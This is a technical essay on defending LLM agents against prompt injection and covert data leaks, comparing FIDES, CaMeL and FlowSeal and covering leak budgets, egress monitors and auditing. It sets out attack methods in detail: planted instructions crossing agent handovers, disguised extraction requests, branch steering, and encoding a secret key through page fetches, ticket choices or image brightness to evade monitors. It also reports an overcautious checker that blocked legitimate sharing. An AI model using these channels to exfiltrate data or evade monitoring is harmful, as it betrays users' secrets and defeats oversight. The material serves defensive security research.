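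When an agent reads even a yes/no answer derived from untrusted text, that text gains some influence over what the agent does next. Costa and colleagues therefore add each value's type to its label so that a policy can make an exception for values that carry little information. This exception makes sense for actions because a yes/no answer can hardly contain an injected instruction.

The exception is less suitable for secrets. A single yes or no can reveal a medical test result, and 128 of them can spell out a 128-bit key. The label doesn't record how many answers have gone out. In any lattice, joining a label with itself gives the same label, so two yes/no values together are labeled the same as one. An operator who wants to limit the total leak has to count the bits separately.

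### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. It tests security by planting instructions meant to divert the agent. Costa and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The basic agent in their comparison puts every tool result straight into its context. The average in the last column weights the four settings equally, and the attack counts leave out cases the researchers thought the benchmark had scored wrongly.

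| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

The policy checks stopped every attack, with or without the hidden variables. The variables recovered about eight points of the lost performance on average and 16 with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. But hiding data also lowered performance. Even without any checks, FIDES's task completion rate was about 24 points lower than the basic agent's, partly because GPT-4o often confused the variables. Many failures were by design. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its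 instructions, which the policy forbids.

The result of zero successful attacks depends on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so no attack could arrive through a trusted field. An operator has to decide which fields to trust without seeing the attacks. The test also hid only untrusted values and left secrecy to the policies.

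Evaluations of CaMeL by other teams found few successful attacks but a noticeable loss of usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it with five models on a version of AgentDojo in which one agent delegates work to others. Attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it, with 949 attempts per model in each condition. The team set no policies, so these figures measure only the protection from fixing the program in advance. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the test couldn't show any benefit for that model.

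On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because CaMeL commits to a program before seeing any data. In some cases, an agent couldn't find records for the dates it was given, so it returned records for other dates, and the program continued as usual.

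*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a greater loss. CaMeL cut the success rate of newly written attacks from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. The PromptArmor filter let through 7.5% of the attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, so the test probably had about 40 cases, and the difference between the two defences could be two attacks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), which tested several models, CaMeL never let through more than 6.4% of attacks, while an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash let through between a third and a half. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simple prompts or filters, in a comparison where its programs were longer than ordinary tool requests.

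### Protected agents that pass instructions on

In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test of CaMeL, all the successful attacks exploited the handover between agents. In their demonstration, the user wants a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague. One agent queries a database, an orchestrator prepares the summary, and a third agent sends it. A planted instruction in the database reaches the orchestrator as tagged data, so it has no effect there. The orchestrator then puts the summary into its request to the third agent. That agent treats the request as coming from its user, and its planner adds an email to the attacker.

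McCullough's result that secure components can leak when connected applies here too. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any such hierarchy with an untrusted tool has this weakness if its agents can freely pass on a tool's results. Their fix gives each handover separate fields for instructions and data. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the tags stay with the data. No attack succeeded after this change.

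### Outsiders who only ask

An attacker may not need to plant instructions, because an assistant that answers messages can misjudge what it is allowed to share. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested agents that hold someone's private records and deal with outsiders who want them. Their attacks disguise the request. In one, the outsider invites the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. In another, the outsider requests the records in a message but has the agent write them on a separate page, so the agent doesn't connect the request with what it writes.

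Their third attack has the agent clean up a list that mixes real records with invented ones. The agent deletes the invented entries, so the outsider learns that the remaining ones are real. This is an implicit flow because the agent never writes anything private.

The researchers first tried these attacks on an agent whose prompt set out strict steps for checking identity and consent. Earlier attacks had extracted 1.9% to 3.0% of the private items from it. The shared-document attack extracted 52.2%, the separate-page attack 43.8% (38.5% in one passage of the paper) and the clean-up attack 75.6%.

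The paper's own defence, FlowSeal, uses software instead of the agent's judgement to intercept every call that writes or shares something and look up who will receive it. If the owner has neither approved nor blocked the recipient, a separate model compares the proposed output with the private records and answers "safe" or "blocked". This model never sees the conversation, so the outsider can't argue with it directly. Leaks fell to 0.5% for the shared document, 2.2% for the separate page and 2.3% for the clean-up. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best prompt-based defence. Each run took 37% longer than with no defence.

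Shim and colleagues didn't compare FlowSeal with FIDES. They wrongly describe FIDES as leaving enforcement to the model, when it checks its policies in ordinary code. The two systems also address different attackers, since FlowSeal's tests don't include prompt injection.

### Leaks through control flow

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means that if the secret changes but the agent's sequence of tool calls stays the same, nothing that outsiders can read changes. This is weaker than noninterference, because the sequence itself may depend on the secret. They chose the weaker property because, they argue, noninterference would in effect forbid every call with public effects after the agent had read anything private.

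In the mailbox example, tracking explicit flows protects the text of tickets and the addresses of page requests. It doesn't protect the channels that depend on whether or how often a call happens:

| Channel | With explicit flows tracked | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket text, request address | Closed | The text carries the label of the mail |
| Choice of page | Partly closed | A program can still choose between two fixed addresses with an `if` |
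| Ticket count, read markers, locked tickets | Open | Each call is harmless in itself |
| Delay | Open | The labels don't describe time |

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies loop counts, error behaviour and timing as leaks that CaMeL doesn't inherently block. For loops where private data determines the number of repetitions, it suggests a strict mode that stops calls with outside effects or requires the user to confirm them. Other options are capping the number of repetitions or combining the requests into one.

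Garby and colleagues found that the interpreter can also leave a variable marked as trusted when its value depends on an untrusted condition, particularly if the program skipped the branch that would have changed it. Peters-Gill and colleagues' version inherits this fault, but it doesn't retry failed programs, so it avoids the leak that CaMeL's retry loop creates.

An attacker can also exploit the branches in a legitimate program. The attacker plants text that makes the quarantined model return a false result, and the program then takes the path the attacker wants. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and describes it for agents that operate a computer through its screen.

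Branch steering can leak data as well. Suppose the user's program asks the quarantined model whether any message is urgent and, if so, creates a ticket with a fixed title. If the model reads all the mail in a single call, the attacker's email could make its answer depend on the first bit of the key. Ignoring timing, a program that can end in k outwardly different ways leaks at most log₂ k bits per run this way. This program can end in two ways, so the limit is one bit per run, which is enough to leak the test result.

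The program could instead have the quarantined model judge each message in a separate call, so that the attacker's instructions would never share a context with the key. Outsiders would still learn whether the user had urgent mail.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the proof for FIDES does not cover the order of calls, timing or the length of network packets, just as Millen's Bell–LaPadula proof did not cover the disk quota.

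### Labels that spread

The rules for combining labels can raise a label as data moves through a system, but never lower it. Over a long task, more and more data gets the most restrictive label, until the policy blocks nearly everything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion, and others call it label creep.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) examined whether a better arrangement of agents could prevent it. They simulated teams of agents that divide up tasks of up to 20 tool calls. Some calls introduce secret data, and each agent keeps the highest label it has received. The simulation contains no language model and no real policy. It estimates the loss as the share of tool calls that touch secret data or are made by an agent that has already touched it.

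Direct links between agents helped, since data that travels through an intermediary raises the intermediary's label too. With 4 sensitive calls out of 20, routing everything through a central agent left the share about 5 percentage points higher than in the ideal arrangement, and a ring left it about 3 points higher. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents also helped. So did adding agents, but that creates more links to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. No arrangement prevented the spread altogether, because many calls depend on the results of secret ones.

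Another approach is to label a model's output less cautiously. Costa and colleagues describe a method that works out which messages influenced an answer, generates the answer again from those messages alone, and gives it only their labels. The new answer depends only on those messages, except that the choice of messages can itself reveal information about the others. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that estimate how much an output reveals about each source. Estimates would block less work, but the protection would be probabilistic instead of guaranteed.

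### Who approves a release

Since labels only rise, a useful agent needs declassification to send labelled data to less trusted recipients. The equivalent for integrity is endorsement, where the system accepts a piece of untrusted data for a particular purpose. A person or a program has to decide whether to allow each declassification or endorsement.

When a call fails a policy check, the agent can ask the user to decide. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) measures how often Prudentia, an agent that builds on the FIDES code, has to involve a person. It reports that tracking labels reduces interruptions, because the agent needs approval only for calls that fail the check. People may consider each request more carefully when there are fewer. But in the study that Anthropic cites, paid developers approved most of the dangerous commands even though each developer saw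 only one, so rarity alone may not make people careful.

A fixed rule can also decide whether to allow a release. FIDES can allow one that the user's request called for, as long as nothing untrusted influenced the decision to make it. Costa and colleagues relate this to an older idea called robust declassification, and argue that such a release is presumably intentional. The rule stops an attacker from triggering the release, but the agent can still misunderstand the user.

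FlowSeal leaves the decision to a model and depends heavily on it. Shim and colleagues prove that no private record can reach an outsider unless the checking model wrongly outputs "safe". When they replaced the checker with a rule that blocked every unknown recipient, the agent completed no harmless tasks. When they let everything through instead, the share of items leaked by the shared-document attack rose from 0.5% to 24.9%.

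The checker also made the agent overcautious. In a separate test, the requests were legitimate and the owner would have agreed to share the records. The agent shared 32.7% of the records with FlowSeal, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% with the other defences, largely because it asked for consent less often with FlowSeal.

The researchers also acknowledge that an attacker could split one fact across several messages that each look harmless. A human or model checker also could not catch a hijacked agent that signals by choosing between equally natural ticket titles.

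### Guarantees and assumptions

The systems offer different guarantees, and each holds only under certain assumptions:

| System | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | Untrusted data can't add a tool call to the program | Trustworthy user request and tool descriptions; a separate data field between agents | False values in permitted calls; branch steering |
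| CaMeL with policies | Also, no tool receives a value that the policy forbids | Correct tags, policies and interpreter | Loop counts, errors, timing |
| FIDES with policies | Secrets don't reach outsiders through explicit flows; untrusted data can't trigger actions that require trusted data | Correct labels; a complete list of what each tool reads and writes | Order and number of calls, timing, packet length |
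| FlowSeal | Private records don't reach unapproved recipients unless the checker makes a mistake | Honest tools; a register of private records; no prompt injection | The checker's mistakes; side channels |

Tracking information flow depends on correct labels, which can be hard to assign. For email, Costa and colleagues suggest taking the readers from the sender and recipient fields and trusting sender addresses that the mail server has authenticated. This is easy to automate, but a web page or a shared document that several people have edited is harder to label. A label that is too permissive disables the protection without warning.

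The assumption about requests and tool descriptions also matters. FIDES normally treats the user's messages as trusted and public, so its policy would not stop the agent from passing the user's request to an installed malicious tool like the ones Jia and colleagues built. CaMeL's planner accepts whatever the user enters, so it would have treated the prompt that an employee pasted in during Anthropic's exercise as a genuine request. Only a label on the credentials, and a policy that enforced it, could then have stopped the agent from sending them to the outside address.

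## Slowing and auditing the channels that remain

Even when software tracks private data inside an agent, outsiders may learn something from the timing and number of its calls. Secure operating systems had leftover channels too. Gligor advises eliminating the faster ones where possible, limiting the capacity of those that remain, and auditing any that are still fast enough to matter. Auditing means recording enough activity to detect anyone who exploits a channel.

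### Eliminating channels

A program can't signal by using up memory if every security level has its own fixed share, but as with reserved processor time, some shares may go unused. Some resources can be divided with little overhead, such as the names that UNIX programs use to find each other's message queues. A hardware bus can't be split this way, but the system can make levels take turns, so that programs run at the same time only if they have the same level. If every waiting program has a different level, all processors but one sit idle.

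*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes two less wasteful methods. In delayed allocation, a more secret level can borrow capacity that a less secret one isn't using, but must return it on demand. To hide whether the capacity was on loan, the system hands out free capacity as slowly as it reclaims borrowed capacity. In manual allocation, the shares change only when a person acts, such as by logging in, through a path that no untrusted program can imitate.

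The simplest way to eliminate channels for an agent is to run it without network access. Anthropic describes a sandbox for Claude Code in which the operating system lets the agent read files and write inside its project folder but blocks the network by default. The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that the sandbox made safe. Users had been approving about 93% of prompts, so the removed prompts had probably offered little protection.

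This sandbox has a weak point because a process outside it decides whether each command runs inside it. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt injection or a careless click can get a command to run without the sandbox. Claude Cowork instead runs its commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The user's stored passwords and keys stay outside, so code in the virtual machine can't leak them no matter how many channels it finds. The mailbox assistant's operator could also move the key out of the mailbox.

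The file-upload attack described earlier used Cowork's connection to Anthropic's API, which Cowork still needs. Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy, a program that inspects outgoing traffic and passes a request to the API only if it carries the token issued for that virtual machine's session. An attacker's account key therefore no longer works. The check had to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. This closes the upload route without cutting the connection, but someone has to write such a check for each approved address.

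Anthropic says that its standard isolation software held up but the filter it built itself failed. This is a company's account of its own products, though it includes failures the company had reason to play down. Zhang and Pei note that agents are less exposed to their attack if they search an offline collection or face strict limits on outgoing traffic.

The mailbox assistant can't work this way throughout, because it needs to create tickets. Its operator has to limit some channels instead.

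### Random identifiers, delays and fuzzy time

Many systems number programs in the order they start. A receiver can start two programs and check whether their numbers are consecutive, which reveals whether the sender started one in between. Gligor puts the rate of this channel at 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning the numbers at random makes the rate negligible and adds almost no overhead. Random numbers would also close the same channel in issue trackers where public and private tickets share one sequence, which lets an outsider infer the number of private tickets from the gaps.

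Delays suit channels that depend on errors, such as a full-disk error. The system waits before it returns the error. Ordinary users rarely notice, but a sender who relies on errors has to wait every time. Gligor recommends letting administrators adjust the delays, because faster computers need longer ones. Delays are a poor choice for channels that use everyday operations, because the delays would slow everyone down.

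Timing channels through shared hardware are faster. Gray (1993), in *On analyzing the bus-contention channel under fuzzy time*, puts the rate of a channel through a shared memory bus at more than 1,000 bits per second, enough to leak the 128-bit key in about an eighth of a second. Hu, at Digital Equipment Corporation, developed fuzzy time to counter such channels by making every clock that a program can read unreliable. On Digital's VAX computers, the clock ticked at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds, and programs received input and other events only on a tick.

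Gligor reports that fuzzy time slowed a VAX by only 5–6%, but it left covert channels with a good deal of capacity. Trostle's *Modelling a Fuzzy Time System* (1993) predicted a remaining channel of roughly 50 bits per second, about one bit per tick, which would leak the key in under three seconds. Programs that need accurate time also can't run under fuzzy time. Vattikonda, Das and Shacham's *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen* (2011) later considered the idea for cloud computers that several customers share.

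The mailbox attacker has an outside clock, so fuzzy time inside the assistant would achieve little. But the harness can apply the same principle to the agent's outgoing requests by holding them and releasing them only at set times.

### What noise costs

Designers can also add noise with spurious processes, programs that change a shared resource at random. According to Gligor, these too can cut a channel's capacity by up to about 75%. The equivalent for an agent would be decoy page requests. If decoys cut the page channel's capacity by 75%, leaking the key would take at least 52 fetches instead of 13, so the attacker would have to wait only four times as long.

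Noise also disrupts legitimate work. Moskowitz and Kang calculated this effect for a database that keeps copies of unclassified records at higher security levels. An unclassified program can update a record only if every copy accepts the change, so a secret program can signal one bit by voting to accept or refuse. The system can disguise the signal by making other voters refuse at random, but those refusals also block genuine updates. The table applies their model to a case with 15 voters, where 13 voters besides the secret program refuse at random.

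| Chance that each voter refuses | Capacity (bits per attempt) | Average attempts for a genuine update |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 28 |

At 20%, the capacity is about 34 times lower than without noise, but genuine updates take 28 times as many attempts. Noise that affects everyone equally therefore hinders legitimate use almost as much as it hinders the attacker.

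### The Pump

A device from the US Naval Research Laboratory avoids much of this cost. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, proposed it for messages from a less secret system (Low) to a more secret one (High). Such messages are allowed, but High's acknowledgements can leak data through their timing, as in the payroll program. The Pump sits between the two systems:

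1. Low sends the Pump a message with the address of its destination in High.
2. The Pump stores the message in a buffer.
3. After a random delay, the Pump sends Low an acknowledgement, and Low can send its next message.
4. The Pump delivers the stored message to High and deletes it once High has acknowledged it.

High never sends acknowledgments directly to Low. But if the Pump didn't adjust to High's speed, a fast sender could fill the buffer. The Pump therefore bases its random delay on a moving average of High's recent response times, so Low slows down when High does.

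The remaining covert channel runs through this average. Suppose it covers High's last 50 response times. If High delays one response by a second, the average changes by only 20 milliseconds, which the randomness can hide. High would have to delay many responses to send one clear bit. This makes even a short message slow to send, which a limit on long-run capacity alone would not guarantee. Moskowitz and Kang call the Pump "quasi-secure" and say that it does not reduce performance when the two systems respond at about the same speed. In *The Pump*, Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck describe the laboratory's work over more than ten years to build the device.

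The Pump would suit an assistant that has to confirm receipt of outsiders' requests. A mail gateway could send the confirmations, with delays that depend only loosely on how busy the assistant is. The Pump doesn't help with the tickets, which carry information from the private side to the public one, because it is for messages that go the other way.

### Fixed formats, caps and masking

Lampson's restricted bill is the model for limiting what a ticket can carry. The assistant could fill in a form with four categories and two levels of urgency instead of writing free text. Each ticket would have 8 possible versions and carry at most 3 bits. A cap on the number of tickets limits the total number of bits. The cap has to count everything outsiders can see, including failed attempts that leave a trace.

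Masking goes further because the user determines the output, so the model cannot encode information in it. Suppose the user gives the harness a list of 20 pages, and the harness fetches all of them in the same order at nine every morning. The assistant then reads the stored copies. An injected email can change which copies the assistant reads, but the site's log looks the same every day, so this channel carries zero bits.

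The copies may be a day old, and the assistant can't read a page that the user didn't anticipate. Fetching all 1,000 pages would solve the second problem, but it would take almost three hours a day at one page every ten seconds. The list must also not depend on the mail. If the user adds a page about treatment after receiving a positive test result, anyone reading the log could infer the result, even though the model did nothing.

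Fully masked tickets, which the user would have to dictate and schedule, may be reasonable only for the few tasks that involve the most sensitive mail.

### A leak budget for the mailbox assistant

A leak budget limits how many bits an agent may reveal through all its channels together. Its size should depend on what the agent protects, as two examples from Gligor show. In the first, a system that processes up to 10,000 satellite images has a channel of 10,000 bits per second. The channel can leak about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the total, and longer use would probably show up in an audit, so Gligor considers the risk negligible. In the second, a system creates 64-bit encryption keys that last eight hours. A channel of only 0.1 bits per second leaks a key in under 11 minutes, so Gligor suggests a limit of about 0.002 bits per second, which is slow enough that a key expires before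 all of it leaks.

For the mailbox assistant, suppose the harness applies these rules to each session:

- The assistant can fetch at most two pages, in any order, from the approved site's 1,000.
- It can create at most three tickets, using the form with 8 possible versions.
- The harness sends all requests at the end of the session, in a fixed order and at fixed times.
- The mail system sends no read receipts, and the assistant can't lock tickets.

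The assistant can fetch zero, one or two pages, which gives 1 + 1,000 + 1,000² = 1,001,001 possibilities. The tickets give 1 + 8 + 8² + 8³ = 585. The attacker can therefore tell apart at most

1,001,001 × 585 = 585,585,585

outcomes, which is 29.1 bits per session. The table shows how the limit changes if the operator restricts the assistant further.

| Rules | Outcomes per session | Bits per session | Sessions needed for the key |
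|---|---|---|---|
| Two pages, three tickets | 585,585,585 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Pages from the user's fixed list, three tickets | 585 | 9.2 | 14 |
| Pages from the user's fixed list, one ticket | 9 | 3.2 | 41 |
| User determines pages and tickets | 1 | 0 | Never |

Even under the strictest rules that leave the assistant any choice, the limit protects the key only for a while. One session a day can leak 95 bits in 30 days. If the user replaces the key monthly, an attacker may have only about 8 billion possibilities left by the end of the month, which a computer can search if the attacker can check guesses. Replacing the key weekly would leave about 106 bits to find, far too many to search.

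The attacker also must not control the number of sessions. If each incoming email starts a session, 41 emails could extract the key in a day. The operator should keep one running total of possible leakage for each secret, across all sessions, and disable the outgoing tools when it reaches the limit. The harness should add the full per-session amount to the total whatever the assistant did. Otherwise the assistant's behaviour would affect when the tools stop working, which could itself leak information.

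No budget above zero protects the medical test result.

### Metere's egress monitor

Metere describes a monitor that applies several of these ideas to an agent's outgoing messages. Its ten stages for text fall into four groups:

1. A clean-up stage removes invisible characters and standardises look-alike letters, spacing and the order of data fields.
2. Detection stages block known credentials, estimate how much hidden data a message could hold, and flag messages that repeat earlier ones with cosmetic changes.
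3. Rewriting stages standardise punctuation, word choice and grammar. One optional stage has a language model rephrase the whole message.
4. Timing stages delay messages, limit their rate and volume, or send filler traffic.

The monitor also keeps a budget for each destination, in the form of a bucket of tokens that refills at a set rate. The detection stage removes tokens according to how much hidden data each message might carry, and when the bucket is empty the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. Because the bucket refills, the budget limits the rate of leakage but not the total. A refill of one bit per hour allows 128 bits in under five and a half days. Separate budgets for the tracker and the website would also add up, as per-tool limits do.

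To test the monitor, Metere wrote 15 programs that hide random bits in text, message timing, images or sound, and a decoder for each. He then measured the mutual information between the hidden bits and the decoded bits. His method gives zero if the output doesn't depend on the input, and includes a standard correction for small samples. Calculating capacity from the decoder's accuracy would be simpler, but it can show capacity where there is none. A decoder that only guesses may be right 51.6% of the time by chance, which the simpler formula would turn into 0.0007 bits.

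With every stage active, 14 of the 15 channels carried no measurable information. The other hides data in the average brightness of each image in a series. Removing it completely would require making all images equally bright, so dark and light charts would look alike. The monitor instead rounds the average brightness to one of 8 levels, which limits the channel to log₂ 8 = 3 bits per image. Leaking the key would still take only 43 images.

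The default settings are much weaker because most stages only record what they would have done, to avoid damaging legitimate messages. Channels that used spacing, punctuation, synonyms or encoded blocks of text remained fully open, although the monitor flagged every attempt. Metere reports an average reduction of 60.2% across eleven text and timing channels, but his results list only ten, and the nine with a default figure average 56%.

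In the timing test, rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the channel open, while releasing messages at a fixed pace closed it. But the agent can still signal by leaving a slot empty, so a fixed pace closes the channel completely only if filler messages occupy the empty slots. Filler is off by default, and a fixed pace also delays every reply.

Metere works for the company that sells the monitor, and he both wrote the test programs and ran the tests, with 20 trials for each text channel at each setting. The zeros are therefore evidence only for the kinds of hidden data he anticipated. The default image setting removes only very small colour changes, and he acknowledges that larger ones would survive it. The tests don't cover an agent that signals by choosing among ordinary pages or among tickets about different subjects. The budget may not catch this either, because the detection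 stage would find little in a short, natural message to count against it. Metere accepts that one bit always leaks, since the agent can choose whether to send anything.

He proposes that others add test programs and measure the leftover capacity in the same way. Results from independent testers would be much stronger evidence than his own.

### What an audit can detect

Auditing is for channels that the operator can neither remove nor slow down enough. Gligor explains that the log has to record which program changed a shared resource and which one observed it. Ordinary logs rarely record this. A single operation may change one resource and observe another, so the log may not show whether a program was signalling or just working, or which program was the sender. An auditor usually can't recover the leaked data, because the sender can encrypt it. The US criteria required that a system be able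 to audit these channels, but didn't require anyone to audit them.

An agent's operator has some advantages, because the harness can record every tool call with its arguments. Lan and colleagues found that network traffic can also reveal leaks that the agent's reply hides. The auditor still has to recognise the signal, though, and the 13 requests for pages that spell out the mailbox key would all look normal.

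Anthropic similarly notes that when an agent follows a planted instruction, the log shows a successful, authorised call. It therefore prefers to inspect what tools return before the model reads it. Isolation can also make auditing harder. A company's security software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so administrators have to export event logs and read them afterwards.

A canary, a unique string that should never appear anywhere else, can reveal copying. After the exercise in which Claude Code leaked credentials, Anthropic's staff discussed the malicious prompt in an internal chat that some of the company's agents could read. They added a canary to the thread so that they would notice if an agent took in the prompt. A canary in the mailbox would reveal an assistant that copied whole messages into tickets, but not one that encoded a single fact.

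A stronger arrangement combines detection with rate limiting. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a check on servers that run a model, to catch attackers smuggling out its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Under stated trust and cryptographic assumptions, the attacker either gets flagged or can't send data faster than the checking policy allows. Such a limit suits weights because they are usually very large files, much as Gligor's fast channel was tolerable for satellite images, but protecting a 128-bit key would require a far lower limit.

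Cryptographers have also shown that messages hidden in high-entropy text can be undetectable to any monitor with limited computing power, under assumptions such as a secret key shared by sender and receiver. Metere cites such work to argue that detection alone is a losing strategy. The mailbox attacker may not meet the shared-key assumption, because the instructions arrive in an email that the operator can also read. An operator who finds that email can decode the log, but probably only after the key has leaked.
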